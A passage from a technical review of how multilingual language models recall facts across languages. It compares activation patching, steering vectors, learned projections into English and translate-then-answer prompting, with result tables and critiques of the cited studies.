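Dumas and colleagues show that the effect of a patch depends on the layer it is copied from. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one asking it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. With patches up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. From about layer 12 to layer 16 it gave *limone*, Italian for lemon, and at later layers *libro*,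 Italian for book.

At the last token, the output language therefore appeared in an earlier layer than the concept. Patching this position in a late layer imposed both, in effect supplying a finished word.

To separate the concept from the language, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the word being translated. They replaced the vectors for the French word for lemon with those for the German word for book, from a chosen layer through to the last. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced the Chinese word for book. The source prompt contained only German and Italian, so the Chinese word could not have come from it. The vectors must have carried the concept of a book in a form the model could express in Chinese.

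Dumas and colleagues then tested whether this concept is tied to a language. If a vector is roughly the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging the vectors for "book" over several languages should keep the concept and blur the language. If the two are inseparable, averaging should blur the concept too. When they averaged over five language pairs, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. But Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the average included a vector for the Chinese word itself, which may explain some of the increase.

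A further test makes it less likely that the vectors carry a ready-made word. The researchers inserted averaged vectors into a prompt asking for a definition, and the model's definitions were about as close to dictionary entries as those it gave when asked directly, or closer. A definition takes many words, so the vector could not have contained the whole output.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used the same method to find when shared concepts emerge in training. They tested 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B on 256 pairs of nouns. In one example, the model has to translate the Estonian word for skirt into French, and the patch contains the concept of a mill, averaged over other languages. If the patch works, the model answers *moulin* ("mill"). They left both languages of the patched translation out of the average, which avoids the problem with Chinese,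 and they scored whole words instead of first tokens.

The patches already worked early in training. At most snapshots and for most language pairs, the model produced the patched concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally. Results were best when the output was English, then Chinese, then Russian. A model can apparently acquire shared concepts early and still be worse at putting them into words in some languages. This fits the late failures that Wang and colleagues found in factual recall.

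Körner and colleagues also read the outputs and found that some apparent improvements were not better translations. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The normal run gave "avocado", while the patched run gave "attorney", the answer in the test set. Averaging over languages had removed the "avocado" meaning, which the word for "lawyer" has in only some of them. In another case, the normal run copied the French word *tour* and the patched run gave "tower". Patching made translations of the rarest words from French and Spanish into English worse.

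With a patch, the language of the original word mattered much less. This is expected if the patch supplies the concept, because the model no longer needs to understand the Estonian word. These experiments are good evidence that middle-layer vectors can carry concepts across languages. But they insert a concept that the target prompt does not contain, so their success can't show that a failing run already had the concept.

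### Patching factual recall

A few experiments apply patching to facts. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) copied vectors between models that were each trained on a single language. They used parallel sentences to find a rotation that maps an English model's vectors onto a German model's. They took the English vector for a country such as France, rotated it, and inserted it where the German prompt named another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a vector from the German model itself and about 50% for a random vector.

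Zhou and colleagues call this flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any rise in the probability of the first country's capital, even if another city remains the top prediction. The experiment still shows that a patch can carry usable information between models that share no weights. The patch may have carried only the country's identity, leaving the German model to recall the capital, or it may have carried the capital too.

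*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing failed recall. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belong to the same person. When the question was in Marathi, the model recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs with the names in Latin letters but only 8.5% with the names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi.

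The researchers found name pairs that the model consistently got right in Latin letters and wrong in Devanagari, 12 for Marathi questions, 15 for Hindi and 24 for English. They then copied vectors from the Latin-script run at both names and the question mark, across layers 12 to 17. This corrected 50% of the answers for Marathi, 60% for Hindi and 71% for English, and the model still rejected all the pairs of different people. The effect depended on the script of the names. In a related test, an English question with Latin names shifted the Marathi answer about as much as a Marathi question with Latin names did, while an English question with Devanagari names had almost no effect.

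These rescue rates come from small samples. In a control where Gopal and colleagues copied the vectors from a run about the wrong person, the push towards "yes" was clearly weaker for Marathi questions, but not for Hindi or English ones. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards "yes" in a model that answers "no" too often. Without any patching, adding a constant to the "yes" score raised Marathi accuracy (averaged over matching and non-matching pairs) from 52.5% to 87.9%, so the model's scores already separated most of the pairs.

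A cleaner test would copy vectors from an English question that cannot contain the answer. Fierro and colleagues did this when they patched vectors from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about Germany, since vectors from a question about France should not contain Berlin. In the middle layers, such patches raised the probability of the correct answer in some languages and barely lowered it in others. So for some languages, the English run seems to produce a better signal of what to look up than the original prompt does. The experiment included no failures, but researchers could try the same patch on English-accessible failures. Lu and colleagues instead keep individual answers out of the vector by averaging it over many questions.

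## How much can a steering vector recover?

Unlike activation patching, a steering vector does not need an English run that already answers the question correctly. Researchers build the vector once from many questions and add it to the residual stream whenever the model gets a new question. The vector cannot contain the answer to that new question, although it may favour common answers. If the model answers correctly with the vector added, the fact probably came from the model's weights.

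### From a patch to a steering vector

Schut and colleagues write the general form of steering as

$$h_l(x) \leftarrow h_l(x) + \gamma v_l$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the model's vector at layer $l$ for input $x$, $v_l$ is the steering vector and $\gamma$ sets its strength. A patch overwrites the model's vector, while steering keeps it and adds to it. The steering vector is usually the difference between two averages:

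$$v_l = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h_l(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_l(x)$$

Here $A$ could be a set of questions in English and $B$ the same questions in Japanese. Differences between questions tend to average out, leaving what the English runs share and the Japanese runs lack.

In this invented example, the vectors have only two numbers:

| | English run | Japanese run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
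| Question 1 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Question 2 | (3, 6) | (1, 7) | (2, −1) |
| Average | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | (3, 0) |

The steering vector is (3, 0). Suppose a third question gives (1, 3) in Japanese and would give (4, 8) in English. Steering turns (1, 3) into (4, 3), so the first number matches the English run but the second is still 3. A patch would have inserted the full (4, 8). If the second number represents the fact, the patch supplies it, whereas after steering the later layers still have to retrieve it. Doubling the steering strength gives (7, 3), whose first number is larger than that of any English vector. Strong steering can break a model by producing vectors that its later layers have never had to process.

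### A vector for converting the answer

Lu and colleagues built two vectors for Llama-3.2-3B, one for each kind of failure they had diagnosed. The first is for cases where the model recalls the answer in English but fails to convert it into the language of the question. The model converts answers better when told to translate, and it uses partly different neurons for translation than for recall. In the late layers, the cosine similarity between neuron activations in the two tasks averaged only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

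The translation vector is meant to make recall more like translation:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \bar{h}_T^{(l)} - \bar{h}_C^{(l)}$$

where $\bar{h}_T^{(l)}$ is the average last-token vector over translation prompts ("Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:") and $\bar{h}_C^{(l)}$ is the average over recall prompts. Both averages cover all the languages and all ten kinds of fact. The two sets of prompts also have the same answers, so the subtraction should remove most traces of them. Lu and colleagues added the vector at the last token of new recall prompts and got the best results at layer 21.

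When the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, the model gave the right final answer 39.56% of the time without the vector and 67.74% with it. Both figures are averages over five languages, and Chinese accounts for nearly half of the increase because its rate rose from zero to 67%. If every prompt counts equally, the overall rate rose from about 50% to 69%.

The vector also changes which prompts have the English answer ranked first, so the two rates cover slightly different sets of prompts. Final accuracy, which is easier to interpret, rose from 20.1% to 31.5% across the five languages.

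### A vector for recalling the fact

The second vector is for errors where the English answer never reaches the top. Because five solved examples in the prompt had helped recall, Lu and colleagues tried to capture the examples' effect in a vector. They ran the model on training prompts with five examples each and averaged the vectors at the last token. They then doubled this average and added it to layer 3 of runs without examples. They didn't subtract a baseline, so the recall vector contains everything the five-example runs have in common.

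With the recall vector, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21 for 51.6% of non-English prompts, up from 29.3%. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct with each vector, based on about 250 test prompts per language.

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
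| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| All five | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Lu and colleagues' headline figures for the two vectors together are an average gain of 19.04 points and a gain of 37.6 points in the weakest language. The table shows slightly larger gains of 21.2 points on average and 39.4 in Chinese, so the two vectors close about half of the original 41-point gap. Most of the gain comes from the recall vector, and the translation vector adds only two points.

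The gains were very large for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which started close to zero, but French barely changed. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the corrected answers were to questions the model gets right in English, so the rescue rate is unknown.

### Why English accuracy rises too

The recall vector raised English accuracy by 10.9 points, although an English prompt has no language barrier to overcome. It reduced errors by about 28% in English and 24% in the other languages. If the vector worked mainly by making non-English prompts use an English recall mechanism, it should have helped English much less.

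A simpler explanation is that the vector, like the solved examples, helps the model recognise that it should complete the sentence with a fact. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, "The official language of Canada is" can also be the start of a question, because the word for "what" comes after it. Lu and colleagues report that before steering with the translation vector, the logit lens often showed tokens they call nonsensical, such as "WHAT". After steering, it showed a real answer such as "mammals". Perhaps the unsteered model was about to write "is what?". Most of the French prompts end in an article, as in *La langue officielle au Canada est l'*, so they cannot become questions this way. That would explain why Chinese gained so much and French so little. Reading the model's wrong answers would help to check this.

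The facts would still have been in the weights, because the recall vector is the same for every question and so cannot supply the fact that Thailand's main religion is Buddhism. It could favour answers that are common in the training prompts, but the vectors also worked on kinds of facts that Lu and colleagues had left out when building them. The results are therefore good evidence that the model could have answered many more questions correctly in Chinese, but weaker evidence that the language caused its errors.

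With the recall vector alone, accuracy is 33 points higher in English than in the other languages. Adding the translation vector narrows this gap to 22 points, but mostly by lowering English accuracy from 72.2% to 63.7%.

### Replacing the last layers

Wang and colleagues tried to fix late failures, such as Toronto overtaking Ottawa, by skipping the layers where they occur. They replaced the last layers with a linear function:

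$$f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b \approx h_N$$

where $h_n$ is the vector at layer $n$ and $h_N$ is the final one. The matrix $W$ describes how the final vector responds to small changes in $h_n$. Wang and colleagues computed this response for 25 correctly answered facts per relation and averaged the results. The vector $b$ is the average of what remains, and $\beta$ corrects the scale. They fitted one function per language and applied it from layer 30 in LLaMA2-7B, near the very end, and from layer 21 in BLOOM-560M.

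Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. These averages include English, which improved as well:

| Model | English before | English after | Other languages before | Other languages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 81.4 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 75.3 |
| BLOOM-560M | 46.8 | 58.2 | 42.6 | 50.6 |

In LLaMA2, languages other than English gained 4.7 points, equal to 43% of their original gap with English. But English also gained 3.7 points, so the gap shrank by only about one point. In BLOOM, the gap widened from about 4 points to nearly 8. The shortcut must do more than fix the switch out of English, because it also improved answers to English questions, which don't need that switch.

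The steering vector may work by removing details that the last layers add for particular questions. Because it is averaged over many facts, it doesn't contain specific associations, such as the one between Canadian cities and Toronto, so it keeps the answer that was leading at layer 30. This would help whenever the last layers add a misleading association, in English or any other language. BLOOM's largest improvement fits this explanation. Its accuracy at naming the continent a place is in rose from 18.7% to 55.7%, perhaps because the last layers had been favouring one continent.

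The reported gains may be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each language to maximise accuracy and do not describe using a separate set of questions to do so. In LLaMA2, the chosen values ranged from 1.00 for Vietnamese to 4.75 for Catalan. They also tested on the full dataset, including the facts they had used to fit the function. The model already answered those correctly, so including them can't add to the gain, but it could make steering look less harmful to correct answers than it is.

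### Steering towards English

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested more directly whether a model does better when its activations look more English. For each language $m$, they took 50 questions in that language and in English and averaged the difference at the last token:

$$v_{m \to \text{en}}^{l} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q_{\text{en}},\, q_m) \in Q} \left( h_l(q_{\text{en}}) - h_l(q_m) \right)$$

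They added this vector to other multiple-choice questions in the same language. They tested Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The questions came from Belebele, mMMLU (a translated test of world knowledge) and mHellaSwag (a test of common sense).

In the smallest Gemma model, steering towards English raised accuracy, most of all at a strength of 2 to 3, and made the model agree with its own English answers more often. Steering away from English, by reversing the vector's sign, sharply lowered accuracy and made the answers diverge. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. However, Lim and colleagues did not compare this with a random direction, so the drop may be no worse than any strong disturbance would cause.

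Steering worked best in the middle layers. On Belebele, the languages that gained most started with low accuracy and used the Latin script. Gains were smaller on mMMLU, which is the closest of the three tests to factual recall, because Belebele supplies a passage and mHellaSwag involves choosing a plausible ending. Steering is therefore likely to help less with recalling facts than the Belebele gains suggest.

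Schut and colleagues also found that vectors for steering text toward a topic, such as animals, worked best when built from English sentences, even if the model was writing in another language. This suggests that models select topics using internal representations close to English, but the experiment did not test whether the text was true.

### Larger models work more in the prompt's language

Steering helped the larger models much less. Lim and colleagues suggest that these models have little room to improve, or that a single straight-line shift no longer fits how they represent languages. The first suggestion is not very convincing, because the larger models' accuracy still varied widely between languages.

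Their own diagnosis, which used the logit lens, suggests another explanation. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in the prompt's language and in English. In the smaller models, the English options were more probable in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the options in the prompt's language became more probable than the English ones from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models showed a similar trend. If a large model answers a Swahili question using more of what it learned in Swahili, steering it towards English could move it away from knowledge it needs.

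On mMMLU and mHellaSwag, steering could make Qwen 2.5 32B's answers more consistent with its English answers but less accurate. The model then repeats its English mistakes as well as its correct English answers. Accuracy could fall further on local facts, which models sometimes recall better in the local language, but Lim and colleagues did not test these.

The diagnosis is open to doubt. The options appear in the prompt in the original language, so a large model may assign them more probability partly because it is better at copying from its prompt. Schut and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 27B and found the English forms of more words in its middle layers than in those of any other model they tested. Lim and colleagues instead measured which language was more probable, so both results could be true of the same model.

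Lim and colleagues also report that a model tends to be less accurate in the languages where it favours English least. For the smallest Gemma model on mMMLU, the correlation was −0.9. They say the link weakens as models grow, which is mostly true on Belebele and mMMLU. But on mHellaSwag the correlation was about −0.9 for all three Qwen models, so working in the prompt's language may still be a disadvantage at 32 billion parameters.

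### A learned projection into English

A fixed vector shifts every question in a language by the same amount. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, let the shift depend on the question. Their method, INCLINE, uses 500 pairs of translated sentences to learn a matrix for each layer that maps a vector from, say, Portuguese to its English counterpart:

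$$W_l^* = \operatorname{argmin}_{W_l} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert W_l h_{i,l}^{s} - h_{i,l}^{t} \right\rVert^2$$

where $h_{i,l}^{s}$ and $h_{i,l}^{t}$ are the last-token vectors of sentence $i$ in the two languages. For a new question, the method adds the projected vector to the original one at the last token:

$$h^{\text{mix}} = h + \alpha W_l^* h$$

The researchers picked $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 for each language and task. In their Swahili example, learning the matrices took 172 seconds, and the model took about 12% longer per question.

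The table shows some of the results for BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. XCSQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense, and MZsRE is a test of factual knowledge.

| Test | English | Other languages | With a fixed vector | With INCLINE | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XStoryCloze | 91.5 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 30% |
| XCOPA | 76.4 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 24% |
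| XCSQA | 76.5 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 4% |
| MZsRE | 96.2 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 6% |

INCLINE did best on the two tests with only two answer options and closed very little of the gap on MZsRE. Even MZsRE doesn't test closed-book recall, because its prompts include context. The learned matrices added only 0.3 points over the fixed vector on MZsRE. With four solved examples in the prompt, INCLINE's gain on MZsRE shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0, so its benefit may partly overlap with that of the examples.

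Results from other models make this more likely. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 2.6% on XStoryCloze in Swahili, where random guessing between the two options would get about 50%, so it must usually have failed to give a valid answer. INCLINE raised the score to 25.7%, still well below chance. LLaMA2-7B-Chat went from 0.9% to 17.7%. Improvements like these probably show a model learning to answer in the required form and have little to do with what it knows.

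It is also unclear that INCLINE moves vectors towards English. In the two-number example, suppose the matrix maps the Japanese vector (1, 3) to (4, 3). With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the formula gives (3, 4.5), but the point halfway to English is (2.5, 3). The formula also makes the vector longer. For Chinese, the best $\alpha$ on XStoryCloze was negative, which subtracts the English projection, and accuracy still rose from 88.6% to 91.2%. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English. Rescaling the vector may be what helps, in whichever direction the tuning finds.

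### Steering towards the other language

Two newer papers find that steering towards the language of the question can help, although it hurt in Lim and colleagues' experiment. The improvement would be unexpected if being closer to English were the key. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, to find a few features associated with each language. Strengthening the target language's features in Gemma 3 12B raised average accuracy by 11.3 points on XCOPA, 4.1 on a test of logical inference and 7.8 on a test of recognising paraphrases.

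*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) covers prompts whose solved examples are in English but whose question is in another language. Shifting the activations for the English examples towards the question's language improved the results of all three models on all three datasets.

Neither paper tests closed-book recall of facts. Their results could also be consistent with Lim and colleagues', since strengthening a few features is gentler than pushing a small model away from English with a vector for the whole difference. But the two papers' results make it hard to argue that steering works because the knowledge is in English. Some of the vectors may help simply by signalling the language or the task more clearly.

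### Choosing the layer and strength, and what steering breaks

A steering vector needs careful tuning. Lu and colleagues' translation vector worked best at layer 21 when used alone, but at layer 25 and double strength when combined with the recall vector. They tried the recall vector at up to five times its size and found that larger multiples added too much noise.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) steered Gemma 3 12B in the opposite direction, to make it answer English questions as it does in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Manev tried 15 strengths at each of the model's 48 layers. German and Spanish needed strong steering in late layers, while Bulgarian needed weaker steering, sometimes in earlier layers. A setting that works for one language may therefore fail for another, and finding the right setting for each requires questions with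 known answers.

Most of these studies report only accuracy, which doesn't show how many correct answers the vector made wrong. Some damage is still visible in the scores, such as the 2.4-point drop in English accuracy caused by Lu and colleagues' translation vector. When Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted an older method that shifts selected attention heads, BLOOMZ's translations into English fell from 46.1 to 2.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

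Manev tested for damage by steering the model on ordinary facts that had not needed correcting. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and the Spanish vector made them worse for 234 and better for 58. Manev scored answers by how closely they matched a target distribution, so not every worse result was a factual error. Both vectors had improved answers on the disputed facts they were built for, at least slightly, so a test on those facts alone would have missed the harm.

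## How much does translating the question into English recover?

Unlike steering, translate-then-answer needs only a prompt. The model translates the question into English, answers it in English, and translates the answer back. This can raise accuracy on tests of factual recall by more than ten points, although reasoning in the question's own language gives about half that gain. Answering in English also loses some local facts that the model recalls better in another language.

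### Three steps that can fail

Suppose again that a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in English and 40 in Swahili, with 35 right in both. It translates 90% of the Swahili questions well enough to answer them, and it puts 95% of its English answers into correct Swahili. If the failures are independent, the success rates multiply:

$$0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.95 \approx 0.60$$

Translating the question into English raises Swahili accuracy from 40 to 60, which closes two thirds of the gap with English. It corrects about 30 of the 35 answers that the model gets wrong in Swahili but right in English. It also loses about ten answers that the model had right in Swahili, five because the model knew them only in Swahili and five because of bad translation.

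If a model answers 70 questions correctly in English and 40 in Swahili, translating through English breaks even when the two translation steps together succeed 40/70 = 57% of the time. If the model already answered 60 correctly in Swahili, they would have to succeed 86% of the time. Translation can therefore help most in languages where direct answers are poor, but models often translate those languages badly. Translation and recall failures are unlikely to be independent, because an obscure name is hard both to translate and to recall. The failures will tend to occur on the same questions, so the loss should be somewhat smaller than multiplying the success rates suggests.

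Examples from Diskind and colleagues show the first two steps failing. Asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district, the model translated the name as "Prikon" and found nothing about such a place. An Italian question about the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz was translated correctly, but the model then named the University of Buenos Aires instead of the National University of La Plata. The third step, translating the answer, can also fail. Lu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B could translate only 56% of the English answers they gave it.

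Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, estimated what share of a model's errors come from mistranslation. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify the causes of QwQ-32B's wrong answers to non-English questions when it reasoned in English. On grade-school maths, it classified 77% of the errors as translation errors in languages with little training text, and 30% in those with plenty. On hard science questions, the shares were 44% and 33%. These are shares of errors, not of questions, and a model that is good at the maths will make few errors of other kinds. Neither test is about recalling facts.

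### The model's own translation or an outside translator's

Before 2023, researchers usually translated the question with a separate machine translation system. That system had learned from pairs of translated sentences that the language model had never seen, so better answers could come from the system's knowledge of the language rather than the model's own abilities.

In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested self-translate, a method in which the same model translates the question into English and then answers it. They tried it with seven XGLM and LLaMA models on five tests of reasoning and language understanding. Average accuracy rose for every model, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and the largest LLaMA model gained most. Since the models had no outside help, their direct answers had understated what they could do. Using an external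 translator raised accuracy further, though the advantage was smaller for larger models.

These tests require little recall of facts, and in four of the five the model picks from given options, so it has no answer to translate back. The direct answers may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers used Google Translate for some of the non-English prompts, which they call suboptimal.

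For small models, an outside translator can matter far more. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Priming Prompting Facilitates Knowledge Elicitation in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used expert translations of English multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy on the Arabic version.

| Model | Direct answer | Self-translation | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini as translator | Original English questions |
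| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 33.7 | 40.6 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| Phi-3-small | 39.2 | 53.0 | 68.4 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 39.7 | 46.3 | 54.7 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-0.3 7B | 32.3 | 40.0 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.9 | 10.8 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.0 |

Google Translate closed between 81% and 90% of the gap with English. Self-translation closed at most 39% of it and made Llama-2 slightly worse. Llama-2's direct score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to produce a valid answer.

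The facts still came from the small models' weights, because Google Translate only put the questions into English. That helped because these models largely can't read Arabic. A language model used as the translator may contribute more. In a question about Yunnan folklore, the answering model chose the wrong option when Google Translate gave the correct one as "Impeded transportation", but chose correctly when a language model translated it as "Isolation due to poor transportation". The second translation is arguably closer to the Chinese, but it also makes the link to an isolated culture easier to see.

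A bad translator can lower a model's score. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested two early chat models on MKQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and scored answers by word overlap. In languages with plenty of training text, Llama-2-70B scored 28.9 when asked directly, 38.7 through Google Translate, and 17.8 through NLLB, an open translation model. The translators also translated the answers back into the original language, so both steps could contribute to the 21-point difference between Google Translate and NLLB.

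### The English route and reasoning in the question's language

Diskind and colleagues provide the most complete comparison on factual recall, covering six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 17 languages. They wrote the whole prompt in the language of the question, so for a Japanese question, the instructions to translate into English, answer, and translate back were also in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and a manual check of 100 of its judgements found no problems.

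Cross-lingual strategies helped all six models on ECLeKTic, a test of facts each drawn from a single language's Wikipedia. The results below are percentages correct, averaged over languages. They are probably one model's scores rather than an average of all six, because their standard errors are the size expected from one answer per question.

| Strategy (one attempt) | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
| --- | --- | --- |
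| Direct answer | 54.8 | 38.4 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 61.3 | 44.6 |
| Translating into English and back | 66.8 | 47.6 |
| Model picks the language | 70.4 | about 50 |
| Model considers where the fact comes from, then picks the language | about 70 | 53.1 |
| Prompt names the fact's source language | not applicable | 51.0 |

On CLIKE, translating the question into English gained 12 points over answering directly and 5.5 over reasoning in the question's language. On ECLeKTic, the gains were 9.2 and 3.0 points. These averages slightly understate the benefit because they include questions already in English, for which the method amounts to answering directly. Without those questions, the CLIKE gains are about 13 and 6.5 points. Either way, reasoning in the question's language achieves roughly half of the CLIKE gain over direct answers, perhaps because writing something before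 the answer helps recall in any language.

The value of English itself varies a great deal by language:

| CLIKE questions in | Direct answer | Reasoning in that language | English route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 64.4 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 37.3 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Arabic | 43.3 | 52.1 | 58.8 |
| Japanese | 39.3 | 52.6 | 67.2 |
| Bengali | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.2 |

In Chinese, the English route scores 17 points higher than answering directly, but reasoning in Chinese recovers 16 of those points. Comparing only the direct answers with the English route would therefore overstate the benefit of English. In Bengali, reasoning in the same language helps very little, and nearly all of the gain comes from switching to English.

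ECLeKTic asks the same 384 questions in every language, so the English route can also be compared with asking in English directly. Through the route, the model got an average of 47.9% of the non-English versions right, compared with 44.5% when the questions came in English and it answered directly. If the route only gave the model an English question, it should not beat English. With direct English as the ceiling, the formula for the share of the gap closed would give the route about 150%. The difference is not large, given a standard error of 2.5 points on the English score, but it makes English with reasoning, at 49.2%, a fairer ceiling than English without it.

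### Letting the model pick the language

On both tests, the model was more accurate when the prompt told it to pick the language in which it was most likely to find the information than when the prompt specified English. The gain was 3.6 points on CLIKE and two or three points on ECLeKTic. The two prompts are otherwise much alike, so this is decent evidence that the model can recall some facts in other languages that it misses in English.

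The prompt that has the model first consider where the fact comes from did best on ECLeKTic, beating even a prompt that named the source language. Diskind and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the fact's origin helps the model retrieve it. But this prompt also tells the model to reason step by step, which the simpler prompts don't, so the extra reasoning could account for some of its lead.

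In one of their examples, the model was asked in Portuguese about the drink *gloriao*. When it translated the question into English, it said that the missing ingredient was lemon zest. When it stayed in Portuguese, it mentioned both coffee and lemon peel and settled on coffee, the right answer. Asked about Stiglitz, it switched to Spanish and named La Plata. The Preconsa example is less convincing as a case of recovered knowledge, because the district shares its name with the company that built it. Once the model had spelled the name correctly in Spanish, it had most of the answer, and supplying just the name might have worked as well.

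Asking the model to answer in its chosen language and then in English, within a single response, brought no further gain. The second answer matched the first in 99% of cases. Once the model has given an answer, translating the question again does not seem to make it try to recall the fact again.

### Thirteen attempts and one answer

Diskind and colleagues got better results from separate attempts at each question. They either ran the question through every language in the test or let the model pick the language for each of 13 attempts, and then selected one answer. They compared this with 13 attempts in the question's own language. The table shows how often the selected answer was right and how often at least one attempt was right.

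| Attempts | CLIKE, selected | CLIKE, any | ECLeKTic, selected | ECLeKTic, any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 in the question's language | 64.1 | 76.3 | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| One through each language | about 72 | 86.9 | 54.0 | 79.3 |
| 13 in languages picked by the fact's origin | 74.4 | 85.4 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

Diskind and colleagues take the high figures for "any" as a sign that cross-lingual attempts reach stored knowledge in the vast majority of cases, but they warn that the figures may be optimistic because some of these successes will be luck. The first row shows roughly how much repeated attempts help without a change of language. Going through other languages adds about eight to eleven points over that row, which is a more cautious estimate of what the languages themselves contribute.

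Even when one of the model's attempts is right, the user often gets a wrong answer. On ECLeKTic, at least one attempt was right 81.7% of the time in the best case, but the selected answer was right only 59.3% of the time. A majority vote works poorly for local facts because the right answer may appear in only one or two languages. A selection method that also considers minority answers raised the ECLeKTic score only from 53.4% to 54.0% when the model made one attempt per language.

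Translating the question into English also compares less favorably with repeated attempts in the original language than with a single direct answer. On ECLeKTic, 13 attempts in the original language scored 50.6%, compared with 47.6% for a single attempt through English, but they used much more compute. On CLIKE, cross-lingual strategies consistently did better than same-language ones when both used the same amount of compute.

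### More consistent answers at the same accuracy

A method that makes more answers correct will also make them agree more across languages. To separate the two effects, Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers to the same question into three groups, according to whether both, one or neither was correct. They then calculated how consistent a new method would be if it changed only the size of the groups:

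$$\text{expected consistency} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s)\, P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the group, $P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s)$ is how often the old method's answers agreed in that group, and $P_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the share of pairs that the new method puts in that group.

Direct answers agreed 49.8% of the time. With one attempt through each language, agreement rose to 74.1%. The formula predicts 68.1%, so higher accuracy explains about 18 points of the 24-point increase. Letting the model pick a single language raised agreement to 70.8%, about four points more than the formula predicts. Reasoning in the question's language raised it to 58.5%, about two points more than predicted.

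The unexplained part probably has little to do with recovered facts. Two correct answers nearly always agree, and a correct answer can hardly agree with a wrong one. The extra agreement must therefore come mainly from pairs in which both answers are wrong. The model is giving the same wrong answer in more languages, which makes it more predictable but no more accurate. Such shared errors would be expected if questions in different languages all pass through the same intermediate languages.

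### Local facts that the English route loses

Translating a question into English can replace a right answer with a wrong one if the model answers more accurately in the original language. Aggarwal and colleagues found that all 14 models they tested made fewer errors about a country when asked in that country's language. One model placed the city of Dharan correctly when asked in Nepali but not in English. Gemma-2-27B's error rate was 4.2% in the country's language and 16.5% in the other languages.

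These figures probably overstate what a model would lose by switching to English, partly because the "other" languages include Swahili and Thai as well as English. The question's language is also a clue, since every question asks for a country. A model with no information about Dharan might well guess Nepal when asked in Nepali, and translating the question would remove that clue without removing any knowledge. Translation can also help with such questions. In Hindi, Llama-3-70B misread Dijon as "De Janeiro", a mistake it did not make in English.

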